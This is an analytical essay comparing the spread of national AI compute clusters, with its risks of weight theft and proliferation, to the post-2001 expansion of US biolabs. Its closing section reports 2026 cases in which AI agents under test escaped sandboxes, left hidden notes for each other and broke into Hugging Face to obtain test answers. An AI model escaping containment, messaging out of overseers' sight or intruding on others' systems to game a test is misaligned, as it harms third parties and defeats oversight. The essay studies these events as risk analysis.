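# Do More National AI Clusters Raise the Risk of Theft and Proliferation?

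## National AI clusters and what they hold

A frontier cluster is a data center with enough linked AI chips to train a frontier model (one about as capable as the best at the time) or to serve such a model to large numbers of users. Many governments now want to control some of this computing power themselves. A national cluster, which officials also call a sovereign cluster, is a frontier cluster that a government funds, owns or hosts to get that control. More clusters in more countries mean more places to keep AI running when one site goes down, but also more places to steal a model from and more organizations able to run or build a dangerous one.

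*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. At that pace, the leading machines become about six times as powerful in two years, so a government that builds only once will soon no longer own a frontier cluster.

### Inside the building

Most of the money goes on chips. A fast network connects tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and software divides a single calculation among them. The people with access include the operator's technicians and administrators, the AI developer's engineers (many of them working remotely) and suppliers' maintenance staff. Any of them could become an insider, meaning a person with authorized access who steals, leaks or sabotages. They often work for different companies, because most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run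 their models, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power. As a result, a developer's main secret is often stored in another company's building.

That secret is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Weight theft occurs when someone copies a closed model's weights without being authorized to have them.

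How much a thief could find depends on what the site does. Training produces the weights, and a training site also has to hold the training data, the code that runs the process and a series of saved snapshots of the unfinished model. An intruder there could steal both the model and the means to build a successor. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, requires much less on site. It needs the software that serves the model, whatever users send in and the complete weights, because the chips compute with them directly. Developers train each model in a few places and run it in many, so most copies of the weights are held for inference. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, because developers now train models partly on answers that the models themselves generate, which takes a good deal of inference.

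### Three kinds of multiplication

"More clusters" can mean more copies of one developer's model. One example is the one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, which Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes as OpenAI's first international deployment under the Stargate name. To serve its models from the site, OpenAI has to store their weights there. The number of developers stays the same, and users still work within the developer's limits, but the same weights are kept in more places. The risk is theft, and its size depends on which attackers each site can withstand. The research institute RAND grades this on a scale from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the top operations of the most capable states).

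More national AI clusters can also mean more independent developers. France backs the company Mistral, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN is investing in Arabic-language models. The main concern in this case is proliferation, meaning that more actors can use a dangerous capability without the original developer's limits. A new developer sets its own limits, decides whether to publish its model's weights, and has to protect those weights from theft, perhaps with less experience. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) also worries that governments seeking full domestic control will steer development toward military uses and provoke the arms race they fear.

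It is less clear how soon this will matter. Chatham House judges that only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier, and that other countries mostly want models for particular languages and industries. But *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a cluster one-eighth the size needed to train today's best model could train an equally capable one two years from now, if its owner had the know-how.

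Last, a country can add capacity that only runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such capacity could run Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, for example, a family of open models for the country's languages. Nobody needs to steal published weights, so theft of weights is not a risk here. Proliferation still is, because the weights are of little use without chips, and a large cluster can run thousands of copies of a model at once. How much one more cluster adds to that risk depends on how scarce chips are for people who might misuse the models. Chips may not be very scarce, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

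A single building can do all of these things for different tenants, and can switch from one to another without looking any different. The number of chips a country announces it will install is therefore a poor guide to which risk they add.

### Where the computing power is

The newest figures by country, released in October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come from customs records, which are informative because almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number,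 but they are weaker.

Estimates for China deserve more caution than the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent capacity abroad, which a count by location assigns to the host country.

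Ownership is about as concentrated as location. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7% of the capacity of the biggest American site.

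New national clusters will probably not change these proportions much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have around 5% of the world's computing power, China around 15% and the remaining countries outside the United States around 11%, which still leaves the United States with nearly 70%. But a country's share is the wrong measure of theft risk, because a site with a fraction of one percent of the world's chips can hold a complete copy of a frontier model's weights.

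### Why governments build their own

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the policy case for AI sovereignty to security and continuity, economic value, local language and law, and influence over international rules. Continuity, or resilience, is the most directly relevant to backup. It means being able to keep using AI after losing a site, a supplier or a foreign government's permission. US policy has given other governments reason to think about losing that permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded the caps, but CNAS observes that they had already shown the United States was willing and able to control access. The June 2026 export order that cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models gave governments a more immediate motive to seek AI sovereignty.

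Other motives have little to do with emergencies. Canada and Japan present domestic AI capacity as a source of economic growth. Indonesia and Thailand want models that work in their own languages and public services. The United Arab Emirates has used its cheap electricity and wealth to bargain for American investment. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants "full-stack" control, meaning that no critical part depends on a foreign company or government.

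Almost no country can be self-sufficient in AI. Tanner and colleagues call it structurally infeasible, because minerals, chips, networks, data and talent all come through choke points in different countries. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Tanner and colleagues also warn that domestic systems may turn out less resilient and less secure than the foreign ones they replace. If so, a government that pays for a domestic backup could also end up with weaker protection against theft.

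### Who controls a site on national soil

A cluster falls under the law of the country it is in, under the territorial principle, but it may also fall under another country's law. Under the nationality principle, a state can regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so an American company that runs a data center in Frankfurt or Jakarta is still subject to American law. For example, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. China has comparable laws.

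Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this situation arises. They searched for projects in 193 countries by asking the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about sovereign computing projects, then used Google and industry databases when it found nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

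American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the figures were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value. Confirmed domestic operators accounted for only 11% of the value, a poor result for a policy that many governments justify as a route to independence.

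Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share over which the United States may have a legal claim to about 76%.

These numbers are rough. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Reliance on American operators would look much weaker if those sites turn out to have mostly domestic operators, and stronger if they resemble the rest, where American firms account for about 75% of the value. Investment is only a proxy for computing power, and public sources undercount China, which probably inflates the 76%. The search question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have drawn in more foreign-run projects than a neutral question would. The sample mixes government clouds and modest supercomputers with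 big AI sites, so it is not a count of frontier clusters, and it ends before the Gulf deals of 2025. Despite these limits, the main finding holds that American operators run 18% of the projects but account for 48% of the value, because their projects include many of the most expensive.

A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control. A government's ability to compel access or shut off a customer depends, as Richardson and colleagues say, on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its plant establishes government control by itself.

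Even a site with a domestic owner and operator depends on its chip supply. Among the 775 projects in Richardson and colleagues' data, every AI project with a known chip type used American designs, and US export rules apply to those designs abroad. In November 2026 a new US rule gave cloud providers 90 days to obtain licenses showing that they served no restricted customers. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), seldon.report's digest of Financial Times reporting, says Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Chips already installed keep working after such an order, but expansion and replacement stop.

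### Probability of loss and value of backup

Whether more national clusters make the world safer depends on two quantities. The first is how much each added site raises the chance that a dangerous capability reaches someone who isn't bound by its developer's limits. The second is how much useful service the site would preserve as a backup in a crisis, and for whom.

When every site holds a copy of the same model, each added site raises the risk of theft, but most of the protection against a total outage comes from the first few. Suppose that sites fail independently and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights. With *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten, and a single theft gives the thief the whole model. A total outage requires every site to be down at once. If each has a 10% chance of being down in a crisis, a second site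 cuts the chance of a total outage from 10% to 1%, and a tenth adds almost no further protection. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any small ones.

Real clusters differ from this model in several ways. One surviving site cannot carry the load of ten, so later sites are worth more than the model implies. A backup in another country helps only if that country shares it, which is why each government wants its own. Failures are also not independent, because one fault or attack can disable or breach several sites together, which is called a common-cause failure. Clusters that share a chip supplier, an operator or a piece of software may therefore fail at the same time and be unable to back each other up. New sites can also attract attacks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that adversaries may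 see data centers as a way to harm a rival. For new developers and published models, the probability of loss depends less on security than on what the owners of the chips choose to do with them.

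## High-containment laboratories after 2001

The United States rapidly expanded its laboratories for research on dangerous germs after the anthrax attacks of 2001. That autumn, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two senators and to members of the news media. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Over the following decade, federal agencies, states and universities built or registered hundreds of these laboratories, and officials have disagreed about whether the expansion itself added to the danger. Microbes are like model weights in that a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, but microbes can also escape by accident and infect people.

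### Containment levels and select agents

American laboratories follow four biosafety levels (BSL) set out in a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. "High containment" means the top two. At BSL-3, staff handle germs that can travel through the air and may cause a lethal infection, such as the anthrax bacterium. The rooms have two sets of self-closing doors, and fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside so air leaks in rather than out. BSL-4 is for exotic agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which often kill and may have no treatment. Staff there wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets, and they shower on the way out.

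A biosafety level (BSL) describes a set of precautions, not a type of building. Technicians can test a sample for anthrax at BSL-2, but an experiment that sprays anthrax into the air calls for BSL-3. Many owners build laboratories to BSL-3 in the hope of future work and then operate them at BSL-2 for years, which makes high-containment laboratories difficult to count.

Federal law regulates certain pathogens and toxins rather than the laboratories that handle them. The government lists those that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants as "select agents", and the list had 66 entries in March 2017. Anyone who possesses a select agent must register with CDC or with the Agriculture Department's animal and plant inspection service, which together run the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks each person who wants access, and the institution must report every theft, loss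 or release. A laboratory that works at BSL-3 only with unlisted pathogens, such as West Nile virus, doesn't have to register.

### From five laboratories to fifteen

After the letters, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main federal funder of this research, identified a shortage of high-containment space as a major gap in the country's defenses. Scientists needed somewhere safe to grow these germs in order to develop vaccines and drugs against them. Congress and the administration responded with about $1 billion a year in new money for biodefense research, plus construction funds. NIAID paid for 13 regional BSL-3 laboratories and two national BSL-4 laboratories, all at universities.

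The best-known measure of the growth after 2001 is *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It counted 5 BSL-4 laboratories before the 2001 attacks and 15 by 2007, including at least one still in planning. Most of the ten additions were not yet working. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that only five institutions had registered BSL-4 laboratories in each year from 2004 to 2008. Seven laboratories were operating in June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once construction finished. So the growth in BSL-4 laboratories can explain very little of what went wrong before 2009.

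Growth at BSL-3 came sooner and was much larger. GAO obtained these figures from CDC's side of the select agent program:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with registered BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Registered BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People with approved access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories more than tripled, but the number of people rose by only 24%. Part of the difference may come from how laboratories were counted. A laboratory in these records can be one room or a suite, and some of the early growth may be existing rooms being registered, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. The number of people is probably the better guide to how much dangerous work was going on, although it includes guards, maintenance staff and computer support.

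Oversight grew more slowly than the number of laboratories. In 2004 there was one CDC inspector for every 17 registered BSL-3 laboratories, and by 2008 there was one for every 49. GAO found no evaluation of how this affected the quality of inspections.

### The anthrax letters and the insider

In August 2008 the FBI said that Bruce Ivins was solely responsible for the anthrax letters. Ivins had worked for 28 years at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, one of the two oldest BSL-4 sites in the country. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine, and in the first months of the investigation he analyzed the mailed spores for the FBI. He died of a drug overdose a week before the announcement, so the case never went to trial.

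The FBI's evidence was partly circumstantial. Ivins had worked unexplained late nights in the laboratory around the dates of both mailings, and investigators believed he had given them false samples. The FBI also relied on genetic markers that linked the mailed spores to a flask in his care. A National Academies committee reviewed that science in 2011 and was more cautious than the FBI. It found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

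The security lesson from the flask holds regardless of who the culprit was. In 1997 it contained a liter of liquid with about 30 billion spores per milliliter. Other staff may have had access to it, and nobody at the institute was responsible for monitoring what scientists removed. Anyone with access could have taken some of the liquid and replaced it with water. A recount might also have missed the theft. Experts told GAO that a loss of up to 5%, or 1.5 trillion spores from the full flask, could fall within ordinary counting error. A thief could also have taken an amount too small to detect and grown more elsewhere.

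Personnel screening did no better. Ivins kept his security clearance and passed a lie detector test about the attacks. In November 2007 the Army both barred him from its high-containment rooms and certified him under its staff reliability program. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, later found little evidence that such programs can identify people who pose a threat. Some scientists told GAO that intrusive screening damages morale by treating everyone as a suspect.

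It is hard to judge from one case how much expansion adds to insider risk. If Ivins was guilty, he was one rogue insider in about 60 years, among several thousand people with similar opportunities. He also worked at an old laboratory, before the expansion. GAO argued that more laboratories mean more people with the skills and access to do harm, so insider risk may rise. That is reasonable, but the risk should then rise with the number of people, which grew far less than the number of laboratories.

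### Texas A&M, Atlanta and Pirbright

GAO also studied three accidents from 2006 and 2007. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped colleagues with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella*, a livestock bacterium that also infects people, into a chamber. She knew the chamber well but was neither trained nor authorized to work with *Brucella*. The bacteria infected her while she was cleaning up, apparently through her eyes, because her safety glasses did not fit tightly. Nobody noticed, and CDC inspectors who came 13 days later for a routine visit listed 47 departures from the rules but missed the infection. When the researcher fell ill weeks afterwards, her doctor took it for flu. A state laboratory identified brucellosis in mid-April, after she remembered the experiment.

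She told the university, which was legally required to tell CDC but did not. In November 2006, GAO's staff visited and asked whether any worker had come into contact with a select agent. According to GAO, every official who knew about the case was in the room, and none mentioned it. About a year after the diagnosis, a watchdog group came across the case by chance in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law, and the university then reported it. CDC investigators returned and found unauthorized experiments, missing vials and animals, and several workers with antibodies to Q fever, another animal disease. CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, the largest in the program's history at that point.

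CDC also had a failure in June 2007, when lightning struck around its new BSL-4 building in Atlanta and knocked out both main and backup power for about an hour. The fans that keep air flowing inward stopped. Construction workers on a neighboring site had earlier cut a buried grounding cable, and nobody at CDC had noticed. Without it, the lightning tripped the building's circuit breakers, which cut the building off from both the main supply and the backup generators. This was a common-cause failure, because both power sources depended on the same breakers. Some CDC engineers had warned during the design stage against relying on a shared generator plant far from the building.

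The building held no live germs because it had not yet opened. But an outside investigator found similar damage to the grounding of CDC's older BSL-4 building. In July 2008 a bird flew into a transformer on the campus, one generator failed and disabled the others, and buildings with BSL-3 laboratories lost their airflow for about an hour. CDC sent GAO studies of how reliable the backup system should be, but had no records of it working in a real power cut.

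In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock infection, escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, and reached nearby farms. Two organizations at the site worked with the live virus. Investigators found cracked pipes, displaced joints and tree roots in the site's drains. They suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the mud off the site. Nobody tested the pipes regularly, and there was disagreement over who had to maintain a key one. The government moved quickly to contain the outbreak because an epidemic of the same disease in 2001 had cost British taxpayers more than £3 billion.

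In 2007 GAO wrote that the risks would be greater at new laboratories with less experience. By 2009 it had withdrawn that claim and said that nobody knew how the risks at new and established laboratories compare. The change was justified. CDC, Fort Detrick and Pirbright all had failures, though they were among the most experienced institutions in their countries. Their failures show that experience gives little protection when nobody checks equipment such as cables and drains. They don't show that new laboratories are safer, because these three institutions also did more of this work than most and investigators examined them more closely.

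### The lapses of 2014 and 2015

A second group of failures came from germs that staff wrongly believed to be dead or harmless. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria with an unproven method and passed the samples to colleagues working at a lower level of protection. Staff discovered the mistake about a week later, when they saw bacteria growing on plates they were about to throw away. Dozens of employees may have had contact with live anthrax, though none fell ill.

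While CDC was investigating, its leaders learned of another case. One of its influenza laboratories had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to an Agriculture Department poultry laboratory. Scientists there noticed the contamination in May, after their chickens died unexpectedly, and told the CDC laboratory. The news took about six weeks to reach the head of CDC. On July 11, CDC announced a halt to its shipments of high-hazard biological material, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

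Other agencies made similar discoveries. *High-Containment Laboratories* (Denigan-Macauley, 2017), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, listed vials of smallpox that had sat for decades in a government storage room in Maryland and a Defense Department laboratory that had mailed live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. A private company had also repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a federal training center since 2011. None of the three incidents caused an infection, severe illness or death.

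The Defense Department case is the most relevant to a network of sites. One laboratory with a faulty procedure sent live anthrax to almost 200 places, and the recipients could not protect themselves because they thought the samples were safe. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) investigated failures to kill pathogens fully but could not establish how many occurred between 2003 and 2015, partly because of how the select agent program recorded them.

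### Nobody counted the combined risk

For its 2007 and 2009 reports, GAO asked 12 federal agencies about high-containment laboratories, and all 12 said that they were not responsible for tracking all of them and did not know how many there were. CDC and the Agriculture Department knew about the registered laboratories, but each institution assessed only its own risks, so nobody assessed the combined risk. Intelligence officials told GAO that they needed a full list of the laboratories because a determined scientist could take a small amount of a select agent to an unregistered one and grow it there.

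The laboratories also had no common standard of protection. Select agent rules did not require specific perimeter controls such as fences or guards, and a GAO survey of the five BSL-4 laboratories then operating found significant differences in their perimeter security.

GAO recommended in 2009 that the White House name one body to decide how many laboratories the country needed and where they should be, and to assess their combined risk. The White House replied in 2012 that it disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that the number of laboratories had risen again and that still no agency or group knew how many the nation needed.

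After the lapses of 2014 and 2015, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) examined the government's own laboratories, covering 8 departments and 15 of their agencies. It looked for policies on incident reporting, responsibilities, training, inventory, inspections and the use of recognized safety guidance. Three departments and 5 agencies had no such policies. Another 5 departments and 9 agencies had policies that left out at least one of the six topics, so no department and only one agency had a complete set. Practice was better than the written policies, since 13 of the 14 agencies then running laboratories inspected them routinely. But senior officials at 5 departments did not routinely see the results.

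Departments later closed many of these gaps. The Agriculture Department rewrote its rules in 2020 and now requires laboratories to report incidents to senior officials within two business days. The Defense Department built a system to spot trends in inspection results. Outside audits thus led to improvements within particular departments, but the question of the total stayed open.

The 2017 review looked at the regulator, the select agent program. Denigan-Macauley told Congress that the program was not independent, because CDC and the Agriculture Department run it and also own laboratories that it oversees. The two agencies had arranged for the Agriculture Department to lead inspections of CDC, but mostly in response to complaints from others. Experts also said that inspectors spend hours counting vials, which does little to stop theft because a thief can remove a sample and grow more without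 changing the count. Britain avoids the conflict of interest by assigning oversight to its Health and Safety Executive, which owns none of the laboratories it inspects. Britain and Canada both regulate all hazardous pathogens, not only those on a security list, and concentrate on the laboratories with the riskiest work or the worst records.

### More incidents or a higher rate

Critics of the expansion have said since at least 2007 that it caused more accidents. That October, Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) described leaks of contaminated waste, dropped containers of live cultures and a shipment of plague bacteria that went missing in 2003 and turned up in Belgium.

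The claim can mean two things. The total number of incidents may rise simply because there are more laboratories, each as safe as before. Or the rate may rise, so that each laboratory has more incidents than it used to. Regulators see neither of these directly. They see reports, and

reports = laboratories × incidents per laboratory × share of incidents reported.

A rise in reports can come from any of the three.

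The first systematic count came from Henkel and colleagues, CDC officials who analyzed theft, loss and release reports from 2004 to 2010. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, summarizes their results in *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). CDC received 16 reports in 2004 and 269 in 2010, a seventeenfold increase. Over the same period, the number of CDC-registered laboratories rose 3.6-fold, from 415 to 1,495, according to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*. The growth in laboratories therefore explains only part of the increase, because reports per laboratory also rose by a factor of about 4.7.

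Even that estimate is too high for registered laboratories, because by 2010 slightly more than half of the reports came from unregistered ones, mostly hospital and diagnostic laboratories that had found a select agent in a patient's sample. Registered laboratories sent at most about 134 of the 269 reports, or 0.09 per laboratory. In 2004 they sent between 0.02 and 0.04 per laboratory, depending on whether they sent half of that year's 16 reports or all of them. Reports per registered laboratory therefore rose between two and five times.

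Most of this remaining rise probably reflects better reporting. Henkel and colleagues credited outreach and the guidance that regulators issued in early 2008, which described scenarios and explained which ones to report. They worked for the regulator and so had an interest in that explanation, but other evidence supports it. Texas A&M's fine came in the same months and gave every university a reason to report. The university had also stopped reporting cases in which workers had antibodies in their blood but no symptoms, arguing that these did not yet count as exposures. CDC disagreed, and one such ruling can change the number of reports without any change in what happens in the lab. The category is also broad, because a "release" on the standard form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), includes a worker's exposure as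 well as an escape past the primary barriers.

The Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick show how much a change in recording can raise an incident rate. In 2010 staff entered the BSL-4 rooms 11,011 times and had 6 incidents, a rate of 0.054% per entry. In 2011 the rate was 0.261%, almost five times as high. CIDRAP explains that the laboratories had started recording pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves to find out which brands were poor. Between the same two years, potential exposures at BSL-4 fell from three to one, and the incident rate at BSL-3 hardly changed.

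The actual rate could still have risen. Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because they have no serious consequences, and nobody knows what share went unreported in 2004.

Severity is easier to measure, because an infection is harder to overlook than a torn glove. The reports from 2004 to 2010 included 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread to another person. With about 10,000 approved workers each year, the annual rate was about 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers. CDC compared this with 15.9 to 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000 workers in other scientific research. The comparison somewhat favors the laboratories, because it compares only infections with all occupational illnesses and counts guards and computer staff among the approved workers. Eleven cases in seven years are also too few to show a trend.

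The newest annual figures, for 2024, resemble those of 2010. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. It recorded no thefts. Nine institutions reported losses, of which one was recovered and eight turned out to be record-keeping errors. The program had approved 8,902 people for access and had 230 registered institutions, down from the 276 laboratories that Zimmer's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reported for 2017.

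A year without infections is weak evidence that the infection rate has fallen. At the earlier rate of 1.6 per 10,000, a workforce of that size would average about 1.4 infections a year and have none in about one year out of four. The absence of reported thefts is even weaker evidence. Henkel and colleagues also found no thefts, but an institution can report only the thefts it detects, and the flask at Fort Detrick showed how little a vial count can detect.

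The White House science office disputed in 2013 that expansion had raised the overall risk. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* quotes GAO's answer: "As laboratories operate independently, the risk is not increased for each laboratory." GAO argued that the total still rises because every laboratory adds its own risk. This is right if new laboratories mean new work, but if the same scientists spread the same experiments over more rooms, the total might not change much. The number of approved people grew by 24% between 2004 and 2008, so expansion probably did raise the number of incidents, though by much less than the number of laboratories suggests. There is no good evidence that the rate of incidents rose.

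### Laboratories abroad

Other countries have also built high-containment laboratories. The *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating and the rest were under construction or planned. The report also scored each country's laws and institutions. Countries did best on biosafety (preventing accidents), less well on biosecurity (preventing theft and misuse), and worst on oversight of research that others could use to cause harm. Because the scores measure written rules, a high score doesn't guarantee compliance, and Texas A&M broke rules that already existed. But a country without rules has no inspectors to send to its laboratories.

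Accident data from most of these countries are sparse. Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed accounts published worldwide from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, 8 of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. The review covers laboratories of every level, including ordinary hospital ones. It can't provide an accident rate because nobody knows how many laboratories or workers the accounts came from, and it makes countries where scientists publish their accidents look worse than countries where they don't. The worst outcomes were also more serious than any in the American reports. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, the infection spread to people outside the institute, and one researcher's mother died.

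Estimates of the rate per laboratory differ widely. In a 2014 paper, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the American reports to estimate at least 0.2% per BSL-3 laboratory per year, or one infection for every 500 laboratory-years. They wanted the figure to judge experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does such experiments, replied that an average over all laboratories is a poor guide to the risk in his own, which has extra barriers and vaccinated staff. He estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found that impossible to believe, because the period is longer than the age of the universe and the estimate allows for almost no human error.

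Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator, which changes the rate by about a factor of five. The 11 American infections work out to about 0.14% per laboratory-year, counting every registered BSL-3 laboratory, or about 0.7% per institution-year. The first rate uses an interpolated laboratory count for 2009, and the second carries the 2008 institution count forward for the last two years.

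Fouchier also had a point about the numerator, because none of the 11 infections involved a virus, which makes them poor evidence about influenza. Six involved *Brucella*, four involved the bacterium that causes tularemia, and one involved a soil fungus. Nor do they show that viruses are safe, since the reports don't include how many people worked with each germ. Whether a worker's infection leads to an outbreak depends on how contagious the germ is and how soon someone recognizes the illness, which took about two months at Texas A&M.

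### What the new laboratories were for

The case for expansion is strongest in diagnostics. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a BSL-3 public health laboratory. By March 2009, all 50 states had at least one. A state with its own laboratory can test a suspicious powder or a sick patient's blood without sending it across the country and waiting behind samples from elsewhere. Each added laboratory therefore benefits the people nearby, even if the national total looks excessive.

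Vaccine and drug research, by contrast, requires specialists, animals and long-term funding, and a few large centers can serve the whole country. NIAID argued that existing laboratories did not have enough space for the research Congress had started to fund. Unexpected outbreaks strengthen the case for some spare capacity. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, work with live cultures of the new virus required BSL-3 laboratories, and those built in response to the 2001 anthrax attacks were available.

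But nobody ever established how much capacity was needed. Individual agencies decided their own needs and built when Congress gave them money. GAO accepted this in the emergency of 2001 but objected that there was still no national assessment more than a decade later. Funding for upkeep was also insecure. NIAID paid to build the university laboratories, but the universities had to cover part of the maintenance and compete for research grants to fund the rest. GAO warned that without secure funding, aging laboratories might come to pose risks greater than their benefits. At Pirbright in 2007, foot-and-mouth virus probably escaped through poorly maintained drains.

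Recent changes in American policy concern experiments more than laboratories. Dangerous gain-of-function research is work that could make a germ more harmful or more contagious. An executive order of May 5, 2025 ended federal funding for it in countries the government considers a concern or judges to have weak oversight. The order also paused such research in the United States until the White House science office had written stricter rules, and allowed the government to bar violators from federal research money for up to five years. It did not create the single body that the Government Accountability Office had asked for in 2009 to determine how many high-containment laboratories the country needs and their combined risk. Inspections of registered laboratories have continued. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30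 business days.

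## AI models that entered outside systems during tests in 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI models from four American developers broke into other organizations' computers while the developers or their contractors were testing the models' hacking ability. These events are the nearest AI counterpart to a laboratory accident, because in both cases people deliberately worked with something dangerous behind a barrier and the barrier failed. Here the barrier was a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no route to the internet. The models were running as agents, carrying out long tasks without supervision. Their usual safeguards against hacking were off because developers want to know the most a model can do before they release it.

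### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. The models ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a store that OpenAI ran internally. The store could reach the internet, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in it. They were looking for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

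According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the warning signs began about two months before the intrusion. Agents in training runs started leaving each other notes in the package store on May 12 and first reached the internet through it on May 26. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. The security staff who rebuilt it did not know about the notes, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents had restored both the notes and the internet connection, and within days they had entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not raise its own alarm until July 19, 54 days after the agents first reached the internet.

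CDC had a similar delay in 2014 with its contaminated flu sample. In both organizations, somebody noticed the problem early, but the people who could stop the work didn't hear about it. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI later worked out that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

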